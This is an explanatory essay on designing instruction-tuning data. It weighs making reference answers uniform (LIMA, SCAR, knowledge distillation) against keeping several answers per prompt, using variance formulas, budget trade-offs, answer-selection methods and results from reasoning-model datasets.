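A developer can remove writers' disagreements before training by giving the writers a style guide, discarding answers that don't fit, or having one model write everything. Supporters argue that fine-tuning mainly teaches a manner of answering, that a model needs fewer examples to learn one manner than several, and that users want to know what kind of answer they will get.

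### A thousand answers in one voice

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known version of this case in *LIMA*. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use when responding to people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples with varied prompts and similarly styled answers. They filtered out Stack Exchange answers that were very short or long, used the first person or mentioned other answers. In the 200 answers they wrote themselves, they kept a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it.

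Crowdworkers then compared single answers to 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 Alpaca examples. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on a few careful examples can work well, but weaker evidence that making the examples consistent helps. In the most relevant comparison, a smaller model scored half a point higher on a six-point scale when trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers than when trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The filters removed poorly rated answers as well as those in the wrong style, so either change could explain the gain.

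Zhou, Liu and colleagues also report that starting an answer by acknowledging the question generally improved results in early experiments. They suggest that this opening helps the model reason. If so, the benefit comes from that format rather than from consistency.

Other researchers doubt that the hypothesis covers everything fine-tuning does. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the change is stylistic but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial. The Rufus-Air results on competition mathematics after fine-tuning on millions of examples also suggest that fine-tuning can teach more than style.

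The argument about predictability concerns substance more than wording, because someone who asks the same question in two ways wants the same answer but doesn't need it in the same words. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) describes fine-tuning two Llama models on GPT-4's consistent answers to paraphrased questions.

### What SCAR counts as style

Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, tested consistency more directly. They divide style into linguistic form (sentence structure, punctuation, layout and small connecting words) and instructional surprisal (how unexpected an answer's content is, given the request). For example, GPT-3.5 reliably answered questions about sorting with merge sort or quicksort, while people sometimes suggested StoogeSort, a notoriously slow method. If a dataset is consistent in both respects, its answers therefore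 agree in wording and, to some extent, in what they recommend.

To separate form from content, the researchers fine-tuned models on three sets of answers: the human originals, the same content reworded by a chat model, and answers the chat model wrote without seeing the originals. With GPT-3.5 as the chat model, the results were:

| Training answers | Coding: pass@1 | Coding: pass@10 | General requests: win rate against GPT-4 |
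|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 26.6% | 41.6% | 1.9% |
| Human content, reworded | 29.8% | 46.9% | 3.6% |
| The chat model's own answers | 31.0% | 47.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-4 rated the three sets about equally helpful and correct, except that it rated the model's own coding answers slightly less correct. The reworded answers were more uniform in form, and the model's own answers to general requests were also more uniform in content. But rewording changes the average style as well as the amount of variation, and GPT-3.5's style may suit the tests better than the human writers' styles did. A cleaner experiment would compare datasets with the same average style and different amounts of variation.

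Another doubt is that some of the gain on general requests may come from the judge's bias toward chat-model answers, since the judge, Llama 3 70B, was itself a chat model. Training on answers by the weaker Llama 2 13B gave a win rate of 6.2%, about three times the rate from training on human answers, even though GPT-4 had rated the human answers more helpful and more correct. On coding problems, which are graded by running the code, training on Llama 2 13B's own answers brought no improvement.

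SCAR itself is a network that learns to score answers from these three-way comparisons. For an answer a that should rank above an answer b to the same request x, the loss is

max(0, α − R(x, a) + R(x, b))

where R is the score. The loss is zero once a leads b by the margin α. The chat model's own answer should rank above the reworded one, and the reworded one above the original. The network trains only on pairs in which both answers pass a quality threshold. It then scores every answer in a new dataset, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring ones.

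The network scores each answer without comparing it to the rest of the dataset, so a high score means roughly that the answer is good and looks like something GPT-3.5 would write. Selecting by score did make the answers more uniform. In Dolly, a dataset written by people, the top 10% of answers varied less in vocabulary and predictability than the full set, and GPT-4 rated them about equally helpful.

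Models trained on the top 25% of coding data or the top 10% of general data matched or beat models trained on all of it. Li, Hua and colleagues also selected from two large public collections:

| Model and test | All examples | 5,000 examples | 2,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, win rate on AlpacaEval | 3.9% (320,000) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| StarCoder-15.5B, average of pass@1 and pass@10 on HumanEval and MultiPL-E | 37.9% (13,000) | 40.1% | 40.1% |

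AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers with GPT-4's, while the other two tests run the code. The smallest subset of the OLMo data was less than 1% of the total. However, the models trained on all the examples were the original developers' releases, so their training may have differed in other ways. SCAR also helps less when the data is already uniform. When GPT-3.5 had written every answer in a coding dataset, SCAR's results were typically within one to three percentage points of those from other selection methods.

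### A less favourable rerun

In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran SCAR as a baseline for their own method. They selected 10,000 examples from each of three datasets, fine-tuned two models on each selection, and averaged scores over six tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding.

| Dataset | Llama 3 8B: random | Llama 3 8B: SCAR | Qwen2.5 7B: random | Qwen2.5 7B: SCAR |
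|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 46.1 | 48.0 | 66.8 | 67.1 |
| WizardLM | 48.0 | 44.3 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| CoT | 38.7 | 39.5 | 60.1 | 60.0 |

SCAR beat random selection in four of the six comparisons, but one large loss brought the average difference close to zero. The setting didn't favour SCAR, because both models were already instruction-tuned and GPT-4 had written the answers in Alpaca-GPT4, which left less inconsistency to remove. Still, the results suggest that selecting for a consistent style doesn't reliably improve reasoning or knowledge.

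Li, Wang and colleagues' own method came first in all six comparisons. It samples five answers to each prompt from the model and favours prompts whose answers differ widely and in several directions. Because it selects prompts for their variety and still trains on one reference for each, it is less opposed to SCAR than it looks. A developer could combine varied prompts with uniformly written references, as LIMA did.

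The advantage also depended on the method's settings. On Alpaca-GPT4 with Llama, sorting the prompts into 500 clusters instead of 1,000 before selection lowered the average score from 50.9 to 46.2, about the same as random selection.

### Replacing human translations with a teacher's

Translation offers an older way to make references agree. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, train a large teacher model on human translations, use beam search to get its translation of every training sentence, and train a smaller student on those translations. Ideally the student would learn from the teacher's whole distribution q, but there are too many possible translations to add up. They therefore put all the weight on the beam-search output ŷ:

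−Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x) ≈ −log p(ŷ | x)

This discards nearly all of the teacher's distribution. On English–German translation, the teacher gave its own greedy output only 1.3% of its probability on average. Yet the student improved:

| English–German student | Human references | Teacher's references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, greedy decoding | 14.7 | 18.9 |
| BLEU, beam search | 17.6 | 19.0 |
| Average probability of the greedy output | 0.9% | 16.9% |
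| Perplexity on human translations | 8.2 | 22.7 |

The student became much worse at predicting what human translators write but better at producing a single translation that resembles theirs. Kim and Rush suggest that a small model does better when it doesn't use its parameters to model the whole range of translations.

The gain is larger in non-autoregressive translation, where a model that chooses each word independently can mix two translations of "Thank you" into "Danke Dank". Gu and colleagues found that training on a teacher model's translations instead of human ones added about 5 BLEU points, although they describe the teacher's translations as lower in quality.

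To examine the cause, Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, paired each English sentence with German, French and Spanish translations, without indicating which language the model should use. An autoregressive model generally kept to one language per sentence, while a non-autoregressive one mixed words from several. Training on one randomly chosen translation per sentence reduced the mixing. Training on the autoregressive model's output reduced it further, probably because that model tended to use particular languages for particular types of sentence.

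They then compared ways of producing the teacher's translations for an ordinary English–German task:

| References for the non-autoregressive student | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Human translations | 11.4 |
| Teacher, sampled | 6.6 |
| Teacher, sampled from the ten most likely tokens | 14.6 |
| Teacher, greedy decoding | 18.9 |
| Teacher, beam search | 19.5 |

Model-written references didn't always improve on human ones. Translations sampled from a model gave worse results than human references. They were nearly twice as varied as beam-search translations, measured by how unpredictably each source word is translated. But they also differed more from the human translations, so variety may not explain the whole difference in results.

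Stronger students gained less from training on a teacher's translations. The Levenshtein Transformer, which revises its translation over several passes, scored 25.2 when trained on human references and 26.9 when trained on a teacher's. Using whichever of the teacher's top three translations was closest to the human one raised this to 27.3. When Zhou, Gu and Neubig trained a series of autoregressive models of the same size, each on the output of the one before, the score hardly changed.

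Current language models are autoregressive and usually far larger than these students, so they need simplified references less. Model-written answers may still be cheaper than human-written ones or contain knowledge that the available writers lack. But the translation results aren't good evidence that a large language model needs those answers to be uniform.

According to *Selective Knowledge Distillation for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2023), the side effects of distillation include more errors on rare words and mistakes that the student copies from the teacher.

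### What a single answer can't show

References that agree are easier to fit but not necessarily better. If a developer discards the four answers to the flatmate request that open with a question, the lowest possible loss on the first token falls from 0.673 to zero. The model's predictions look better because the target is simpler, but the advice is the same.

LIMA gives an example of how a model's fit to reference answers can be a poor guide to the quality of its own answers. As training continued, the model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, but ChatGPT's ratings of the model's own answers rose.

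The discarded questions were also acceptable answers. A test that collects one answer per prompt can't detect their loss, because a model that always gives good advice scores the same as one that gives advice 60% of the time and equally good questions 40% of the time. LIMA's human comparison, AlpacaEval and BLEU all use one answer per prompt. SCAR's coding tests are a partial exception, because pass@10 allows ten attempts, and it rose when the references were more uniform. This is evidence against the idea that uniformity stops a model from finding a working program, but the model may still produce less varied working programs.

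Yun and colleagues drew 32 answers to each of 805 AlpacaEval questions and, for each question, kept the answer that a reward model scored highest, which should favor varied answers. Chat templates still beat simple prompts, even though simple prompts had produced more varied answers. Models trained on plain instructions did even better, so a rigid chat format wasn't necessary for quality.

A narrow style may also be fragile. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports that adding "Do not use any commas in your response" to a question can make a tuned model's answer much poorer. Unrestricted answers won 77% to 100% of comparisons with answers written under trivial restrictions like this one. Models without instruction tuning showed no systematic decline, and the paper concludes that tuning makes a model's competence depend on a few surface templates. But instruction tuning often includes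 preference training, so uniform references may not be the cause. Jiang and colleagues found similar answers across deployed models. If many of these come from shared reference styles, users can't avoid the problem by switching models.

### The same policy in different words

References can agree on policy without agreeing on wording. A style guide might tell writers to ask a question whenever their advice depends on something the user left out. The request about the flatmate doesn't say whether she knows there is a problem, so all ten writers would ask, each in their own way. A different guide might tell them all to open with "That sounds frustrating." The model could predict that opening perfectly, but in the next sentence six writers would still give advice and four would ask a question.

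Most of the experiments varied wording or content and left policy alone:

| Experiment | What became more uniform |
|---|---|
| LIMA's filtered data | form and quality together |
| SCAR's reworded answers | mainly form |
| SCAR's answers by a chat model | form and content, and possibly policy |
| Sequence-level distillation | the choice among translations of the same sentence |
| Three-language translation | the choice of language, the nearest equivalent to a policy |

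LIMA did set a policy for harmful requests, but its training data included only 13 of them, with carefully written full or partial refusals. The tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When one user planned to drug a neighbour's barking dog, the model recommended a medicine. A uniform tone evidently didn't ensure a reliable policy, though results from 13 examples are weak evidence about whether more refusals would have.

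There is some evidence that wording can vary without weakening a policy. In a pilot for *PersonaFactory* (2026), a model wrote replies in different assistant personas. The intended styles were easy to recognise, and the replies followed explicit instructions about format and length as often as before. The pilot examined only the training data, not models trained on it.

Setting a policy can also exclude good answers. If direct advice and a question are both good responses to the flatmate request, a rule that requires the question excludes the advice, even if writers can word the question however they like. This is easier to justify when inconsistency itself does harm, as when a model refuses a dangerous request only some of the time.

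## When do several references per prompt help?

A developer can keep several different references for each prompt instead of making them agree. If a dataset keeps a random two of the ten answers to the flatmate request, there is a 53% chance that they include both direct advice and a question. The chance is 80% with three answers and 92% with four.

Extra references also limit the damage from memorisation. Suppose a model memorises K references, drawn independently from writers who split 60/40, and gives each kind of answer as often as it occurs among them. Averaged over many such datasets, the chance that two of its answers are of the same kind is

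0.52 + 0.48/K

This is 1 for one reference, 0.76 for two and 0.64 for four, and it approaches the writers' own 0.52 as K grows.

Translation researchers had several references for some sentences well before chat models existed, but they mostly used them for testing, as Ott and colleagues did with their ten translations per sentence. Zhou, Gu and Neubig trained on more than one reference per sentence in their three-language experiment. The non-autoregressive model mixed the languages, but the autoregressive one mostly didn't. Extra references can therefore hurt a model that can't keep different answers separate.

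Language models can mostly learn several good answers to the same prompt without blending them, so the question is whether the extra answers are worth their cost. Amin and colleagues treat this as a choice between spending a data budget on new prompts or on more answers to existing ones.

### What a second answer adds

When a model's parameters are fixed, its average loss on N prompts with K answers each still depends on which prompts and answers are in the dataset. Answers to some prompts are harder to predict than answers to others, and answers to the same prompt also differ in how predictable they are.

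Let g(x) be the model's average loss over all the answers that writers might give to prompt x. The across-prompt variance, V_x, is the variance of g(x) across prompts. The within-prompt variance, V_y|x, is the variance of the loss among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

The average loss on K answers to one random prompt has variance V_x + V_y|x/K. Averaging cancels some of the differences between the answers, but all K answers share one prompt, so V_x stays the same. The N prompts are independent of each other, so averaging over them divides the total by N:

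Variance = V_x/N + V_y|x/(NK)

More prompts shrink both terms, while more answers per prompt shrink only the second. For Gold, a dataset of instructions with many answers each, Amin and colleagues estimated that V_y|x is 0.751 times V_x. If V_x is 1, then 100 prompts with one answer each give a variance of 0.0175. A second answer to every prompt lowers it to 0.0138, and sixteen answers lower it to 0.0105, but adding answers can't bring it below 0.01. Using 200 prompts with one answer each gives 0.0088. New prompts are therefore always the better choice if they cost nothing extra.

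The formula also gives the number of single-answer prompts that would have the same effect as extra answers. With Gold's ratio, adding a second answer to every prompt has the same effect as adding 27% more single-answer prompts, and an unlimited number of answers per prompt has the same effect as adding 75% more.

The formula describes a measurement of loss, not the result of training. Amin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Under standard assumptions, parts of that bound shrink as 1/√N and parts as 1/√(NK), so here too, extra answers reduce only part of it. But an upper bound can't show how much a particular model will improve.

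The variance ratio is also an imperfect guide to how a model should be trained. Good answers to a request for a poem are less predictable than good answers to a request for a definition, even for a model that exactly matches the writers it imitates. This difference raises V_x, even though it isn't an error that training should correct. Applying the same decomposition to the model's updates instead of its loss would avoid the problem but take more computation.

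### The best number of answers for a budget

Suppose each prompt costs C_p, each answer costs C_r, and the developer has a fixed amount to spend. The total cost is N(C_p + K C_r), so keeping more answers per prompt means buying fewer prompts. Replacing N in the variance formula with the number of prompts the budget allows gives

Variance = (V_x + V_y|x/K)(C_p + K C_r) / budget

When the brackets are multiplied out, only two of the four terms depend on K:

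V_x C_r K + V_y|x C_p/K

The first grows as answers crowd out prompts, and the second shrinks as the answers to each prompt average out. Their sum is smallest where the derivative is zero, which is where V_x C_r = V_y|x C_p/K². The best number of answers is therefore

K* = √[(V_y|x/V_x) × (C_p/C_r)]

With Gold's ratio of 0.751 and prompts that cost ten times as much as answers, K* is √7.51, or 2.74. A developer has to choose a whole number. If a prompt costs $10, an answer costs $1 and the budget is $1,716, the options include these:

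| Answers per prompt | Prompts | Variance, compared with one answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 143 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 132 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 66 | 1.41 |

On a fixed budget, three reference answers per prompt work best, and two are nearly as good. Sixteen are much worse than one, because the same money then pays for fewer than half as many prompts.

Keeping several answers is worthwhile when K* is greater than 1, which means when

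V_y|x/V_x > C_r/C_p

In their main text, Amin and colleagues misprint the right-hand side as C_r/C_r, which always equals 1. Their appendix has the correct version. At ten to one, the correct threshold is 0.1, which Gold easily passes, but Gold would fail the misprinted condition.

Even the correct condition is slightly too loose, because K* could be 1.1 and the number of answers must be a whole number. Comparing two answers directly with one gives a threshold twice as high, 2C_r/C_p. If two answers are no better than one by this comparison, no larger number is better either.

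To estimate the ratio, Amin and colleagues suggest taking 50 to 100 prompts, generating 8 to 16 answers to each, and computing an existing model's loss on every answer. The variance of the losses among answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, estimates V_y|x. The variance between the prompts' average losses overestimates V_x, because each average comes from only a few answers and is noisy. Subtracting the estimate of V_y|x, divided by the number of answers per prompt, corrects for this.

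A simulation with known answers tested the budget rule. Each prompt was a list of five random numbers, and each response was a single number near one of three equally likely values. The budget for each dataset was 400 units, with each prompt using 4 units and each response using 1, so the options ran from 80 prompts with one response each to 20 prompts with sixteen each. The rule predicted that about 5.3 responses per prompt would work best. Averaged over eight repetitions, small networks trained on these datasets did best with six to eight responses per prompt and worse with far fewer or far more.

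### Four datasets and seven models

For language models, Amin and colleagues mainly fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. They measured the average loss per token on reference answers to new prompts. Going from one randomly chosen answer per prompt to two had these effects:

| Dataset | V_y\|x/V_x | Loss with one answer | Loss with two | Reduction |
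|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming contests) | 1.102 | 0.792 | 0.712 | 10.1% |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.751 | 1.556 | 1.515 | 2.6% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 0.136 | 1.052 | 1.038 | 1.3% |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.122 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 1.8% |

The two datasets with high ratios gained more than the two with low ratios, as the theory predicts. But Nectar gained more than UltraFeedback despite its lower ratio. The sizes of the gains don't match the formula closely either. It predicts that a second answer removes 26% of the variance for CodeContests and 21% for Gold, yet the loss fell about twice as much on CodeContests. The ratio seems useful for telling large gains from small ones but not for ranking similar datasets, though this is based on only four datasets, which also differ in subject and number of prompts.

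These results don't test the budget rule, because the second answer was added without giving up any prompts. At ten to one, the threshold for keeping two answers is 0.2, so under the rule a developer would spend the money on new prompts for both Nectar and UltraFeedback. Adding the second answer still lowered the loss on both datasets, because extra data seldom hurts when no prompts are given up for it.

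Amin and colleagues also trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on Gold with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 random answers per prompt. The loss fell with each increase in the number of answers for every model. The total drop from 1 answer to 16 ranged from 0.07 for a Qwen model to 0.16 for a Gemma model. A version of Llama without instruction tuning showed the same trend.

For the main Llama model, four doublings of the number of references per prompt lowered the loss by 0.041, 0.027, 0.026 and 0.021 in turn. In the variance formula, each doubling removes half as much variance as the one before, so the fourth removes only an eighth as much as the first. But the fourth doubling lowered the loss by about half as much as the first. A trained model's loss doesn't have to fall in proportion to the variance, but the gains shrank slowly enough to suggest that something besides lower variance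 also helped.

Some of the benefit of using several references could come from repeating each one less. The main runs all had the same number of training updates, whatever the value of K. Gold has 800 training prompts, so one answer each makes 800 pairs and sixteen make 12,800. The model trained on the smaller set therefore saw each pair sixteen times as often. Amin and colleagues call this design conservative, since the larger datasets got no extra training. But repeated passes over the same references push a model towards those exact strings, which raises its loss on other good answers. Adding 12,000 new prompts with one answer each would have reduced repetition just as well. Stopping each run when its validation loss was lowest would make the comparison fairer.

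A lower loss also didn't mean that the first attempt at a program was more likely to be correct. On CodeContests, pass@1 was 4.19% with one random answer per prompt and 4.13% with two. Pass@16 rose from 14% with one answer to 17% with two, then fell to 13% with four, although the loss kept falling. The test had only 100 problems, so the pass@16 differences amount to three or four problems and could easily be chance.

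### Near-duplicates and data augmentation

If several references help because they show the model different kinds of answer, near-copies of one answer should help much less. Amin and colleagues built a dataset, MOSAIC-1K, that can be used to test this. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, wrote its 1,000 items on code, reasoning, creative writing and advice. Each item has four versions of a request and four answers to each version. The answers are meant to differ in substance. For example, for a user who wants less screen time before bed, one answer suggests a curfew that gets earlier over three weeks, and another suggests switching to calmer programmes.

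The researchers then trained on different parts of this grid:

| Training data for each item | Pairs | Loss | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, one answer | 1 | 1.691 | 0.707 |
| One request, four distinct answers | 4 | 1.622 | 0.713 |
| Four versions of the request, each with a distinct answer | 4 | 1.616 | 0.712 |
| Four versions of the request, each with a near-duplicate answer | 4 | 1.630 | 0.714 |
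| Four versions of the request, four answers to each | 16 | 1.566 | 0.715 |

Coverage is the similarity in meaning between each held-out reference and the closest of 16 answers sampled from the model, averaged over references.

Training on four wordings of a request, each with a different answer, worked about as well as training on one wording with four answers. This supports the idea that near-duplicate prompts can substitute for several references per prompt. If 1,000 prompts consist of 250 requests in four wordings each, training on one answer per prompt is roughly like training on 250 prompts with four answers each.

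The comparison with near-duplicate answers gives less support to the theory. Amin and colleagues describe near-duplicates as substantially weaker, but they reduced loss by 0.061, which is 81% of the 0.075 reduction from distinct answers. At most about a fifth of the reduction in loss can therefore have come from the answers being distinct. Coverage was slightly higher with near-duplicates than with distinct answers.

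Much of the benefit of having several references per prompt may come from ordinary data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training examples, such as mirrored photographs for an image classifier, so that the model learns which details don't matter. Four rewordings of "Talk to her this week" would teach a model that the exact words are unimportant and would lower its loss on direct advice written by other people, but they would teach it nothing about asking a question first.

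The experiment doesn't show whether the reworded requests or the reworded answers caused the effect, because no condition paired a single request with four near-duplicate answers. Repetition may also have contributed. Amin and colleagues say they matched training updates in their main experiments but don't say whether they did so in this one. If they did, the model trained on single pairs saw each pair four times as often as the models trained on four.

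### Which answers to keep

Developers who generate answers with a model often produce many candidates and keep a few. How they choose determines what the fine-tuned model learns to imitate.

Random selection preserves the candidates' distribution. If 40% of the candidates for the flatmate request contain a question, then on average 40% of the randomly selected ones do too. Amin and colleagues prove that the training update then has the same average as an update on the full distribution of candidates, and a variance proportional to 1/K.

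Keeping only the highest-scoring candidates narrows the distribution of answers, and generating more candidates narrows it further. Suppose some answers to a prompt give direct advice and others ask a question. A scoring model gives all direct advice a 7, nine in ten questions a 5, and the remaining questions a 9. Direct advice is more common and scores higher on average. Yet if the developer generates 64 candidates and keeps the best two, both will be questions about 73% of the time. This happens only about 3% of the time with four candidates, but almost always with 256. With many candidates, selection favors the kind of answer that produces the most very high scores, even if another kind is usually better.

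In the simulation with three equally valid responses, the scoring rule favoured the middle one. Selecting the best-scoring candidates therefore kept mostly middle responses, and on average the resulting updates pointed away from the direction that would have fitted all three. Increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 128 strengthened the bias.

When K is small, random selection often gets the proportions of each kind of answer wrong. If 60% of writers give direct advice and 40% ask a question, five random answers will contain exactly three pieces of advice and two questions only 35% of the time. If someone had labelled the candidates by kind, the developer could take exactly three and two. That would keep the right proportions on every prompt and remove the part of the variance that comes from chance differences in the mix.

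Candidates don't usually come with such labels, so Amin and colleagues use a measure of similarity between texts. Their method, GRADES, picks the set S of K answers that makes the following sum large:

F(S) = Σᵢ qᵢ^α × max over j in S of (qⱼ^α × sᵢⱼ)

qᵢ is the score of candidate i, rescaled to be positive, sᵢⱼ is the similarity of candidates i and j, and α sets how much the scores matter. When α is zero, the sum is large if every candidate has a close match among the answers in S. The method starts with S empty and repeatedly adds the answer that raises F most. This always reaches at least 63% of the highest possible value of F, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of the trained model.

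Selecting for diversity alone also changes the distribution. If the method picks two answers and the similarity measure clearly separates direct advice from questions, it picks one of each, whether the candidates split 60/40 or 90/10. This suits a developer who wants to cover the range of acceptable answers but not one who wants to reproduce how often writers gave each kind. The selection also depends on the similarity measure. Amin and colleagues warn that two programs can look different but use the same algorithm, so a general measure of textual similarity may treat them as distinct answers.

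With sixteen answers per prompt on Gold, the methods gave these results:

| Selection | Loss on references | Coverage | Variety of 16 answers | Highest reward among 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.441 | 0.803 | 0.287 | 8.30 |
| Best-scoring | 1.483 | 0.796 | 0.240 | 11.15 |
| Diverse | 1.446 | 0.805 | 0.333 | 8.43 |
| Scores and diversity combined | 1.449 | 0.807 | 0.286 | 9.28 |

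Each method did best on roughly the measure it was designed for. Random selection fitted the references most closely, best-scoring selection earned the highest reward, and diverse selection produced the most varied answers. Under random selection, answers were slightly less varied with sixteen references per prompt than with one (0.287 against 0.301), so keeping more references doesn't necessarily make a model more varied. It can also make an overly varied model match its references more closely.

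With eight answers per prompt, the average reward rose as expected when α went from 0 to 0.25, but then fell steadily up to an α of 2, so α did not trade off diversity and reward smoothly. Selecting purely for the best score still gave the highest average reward.

On CodeContests, best-scoring selection gave a slightly higher pass@16 than random selection with one, two and four answers per prompt, although the differences were only one or two problems out of 100. If the goal is to give one acceptable answer, and the scoring model can recognise correct ones, losing some other kinds of answer may not matter.

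### Candidates represent the model that wrote them

Extra answers are easy to get mainly because a language model can write them. But sixteen answers sampled from a model reflect that model's distribution and add no new information about what human writers would have done. Suppose 40% of human writers would ask the flatmate question, but only 10% of the model's answers would include it. Two sampled answers give a rough estimate of the model's 10% and a hundred give a precise one, but sampling more answers doesn't move the estimate towards 40%. With greedy decoding, the extra answers are even less useful because they are all the same.

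Amin and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the expected loss is at most the largest possible loss times the total variation distance between the model and the writers. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of answers. In the flatmate example, the questions alone make it at least 0.3. The bound doesn't depend on the number of answers per prompt, so averaging over more answers can't remove this error.

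Amin and colleagues point out that small open models, such as versions of Pythia, generated the reference answers in Gold. A lower loss on Gold therefore means closer imitation of models much weaker than the ones researchers were fine-tuning. When the number of randomly selected answers per prompt rose from one to sixteen, the loss fell from 1.556 to 1.441, but the highest reward among 16 sampled answers also fell, from 10.63 to 8.30. The reward may have fallen because the tuned model imitated the weaker models more closely.

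A developer who wants to capture human disagreement has to pay people for the extra answers, which changes the cost ratio. If a writer's answer costs as much as a prompt, two answers per prompt are worthwhile only when V_y|x is more than twice V_x, and none of the four datasets met that condition.

### More solutions or more problems

Datasets for training models to reason at length often contain many solutions per problem. A strong teacher model can solve the same mathematics problem repeatedly, and each solution may take a different route. The solutions usually reach the same correct result, so they disagree less than ten answers about a flatmate do.

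To compare more solutions with more problems, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, fixed the size of each dataset at 31,600 examples. With one answer per question a dataset could have up to 31,600 questions, and with sixteen it had about 2,000. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wrote the answers, and the student was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers also varied how strictly they removed duplicate questions. For datasets of science questions, the average scores on eight tests of mathematics, coding and science were:

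| Duplicate questions | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 35.5 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 35.0 | 35.8 | 36.2 |
| Similar questions removed | 34.2 | 34.9 | 36.1 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points. Extra answers helped most where the researchers had removed similar questions, and barely helped where they had kept duplicates. That fits the idea that duplicate questions already supply several answers to the same problem.

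However, the variance formula doesn't predict that sixteen answers per prompt would do as well as one here, because for a fixed number of pairs, the variance is always lower with new prompts. Guha and colleagues suggest that more varied questions may help little on these tests, at least when the answers become more varied. In the formula, V_x may be small for this kind of data. Alternatively, the variance of the loss may be a poor guide to accuracy on reasoning tests.

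Results in the other subjects were similar. For mathematics, four answers per question did best and sixteen came second, while for coding the options scored similarly. Guha and colleagues chose sixteen for all three subjects because it let them build a much larger dataset from the same questions. Their final dataset has 1.2 million examples.

They also tried keeping only the better answers. For each method, they generated 63,200 answers and kept half. Training on a random half gave an average mathematics score of 41.6, compared with 41.1 for the shortest answers and 40.0 for answers that a GPT model had checked. Some filters scored higher on coding and science, but no method clearly beat training on all the answers. So random selection was hard to improve on even when the goal was accuracy rather than matching a distribution.

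The choice of teacher mattered more. Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model, raised the average score by 1.9 points for coding data and 2.6 for mathematics data. QwQ-32B scores lower than DeepSeek-R1 on several of the tests, so the strongest model is not necessarily the best source of references.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, reached a different conclusion about prompts and answers. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher to build seven datasets of increasing size, from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. The first four had one answer per prompt and differed in the number of prompts. The fifth and sixth increased both the number of prompts and the number of answers per prompt. The seventh had about the same prompts as the sixth but nearly twice as many answers to each.

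They then fitted the following equation to the results, where x is the number of prompts, y is the number of answers per prompt, and z is the average accuracy on two mathematics exams and two sets of coding problems:

z = a log₂ x + b log₂ y + c

The estimates were 4.831 for a, the coefficient for prompts, and 2.635 for b, the coefficient for answers, so Liu and colleagues conclude that more prompts probably help more than additional answers. The equation fitted closely, but it used seven data points to estimate three numbers. The numbers of prompts and answers also rose together in some of the datasets, which makes their effects hard to separate. And because the researchers first rescaled both logarithms to have the same spread, each coefficient measures the effect of a typical step in that quantity within these seven datasets, not the effect of doubling it.

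The conclusion conflicts less with the *OpenThoughts* results than it seems to. Liu and colleagues let the total number of examples grow, while Guha and colleagues held it fixed. Both found extra answers useful when new questions are hard to get. In the last of the seven datasets, the extra answers raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 exam from 41.3% to 49.3%.

Less repetition can't easily explain that gain, because Liu and colleagues trained on each dataset until accuracy stopped rising. Accuracy rose for about five passes on both the sixth and the seventh dataset, and the model trained on the seventh was more accurate throughout. Repeated passes evidently helped here, though they may have hurt the single-answer runs on Gold. This difference could come from what was measured, since LIMA's answers also improved while its loss on held-out references rose.

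The larger dataset helped less after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Before that training, the model fine-tuned on the seventh dataset scored 6.6 points higher on the AIME 2024 exam than the model fine-tuned on the fifth, which had fewer prompts and fewer answers per prompt. Afterwards, the gap was 1.6 points.

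## Can the model be told which kind of answer to give?

Several references show a model that a prompt has more than one kind of good answer, but not when to give which. A developer can supply that information by adding a label to the prompt. If z is the kind of answer, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all the kinds. The factor p(z | x) covers the choice of a kind, and p(y | x, z) covers the wording once the kind is settled.

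Of the ten reference answers to the flatmate request, six are direct and open with "Talk", and four ask a question first and open with "Have". Without labels, the lowest possible loss on the first token is therefore 0.673. If each prompt also contains the label "direct" or "asks first", the label determines the first token, and the lowest possible loss on it is zero. Labelling also keeps all ten answers, unlike discarding the four questions.

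*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a label lowers the best achievable loss by its conditional mutual information with the answer. This is how much the label reveals about the answer beyond what the prompt reveals. In the flatmate example, the reduction is the whole 0.673 at the first token. A label that only repeated the subject of the request would not lower the best achievable loss.

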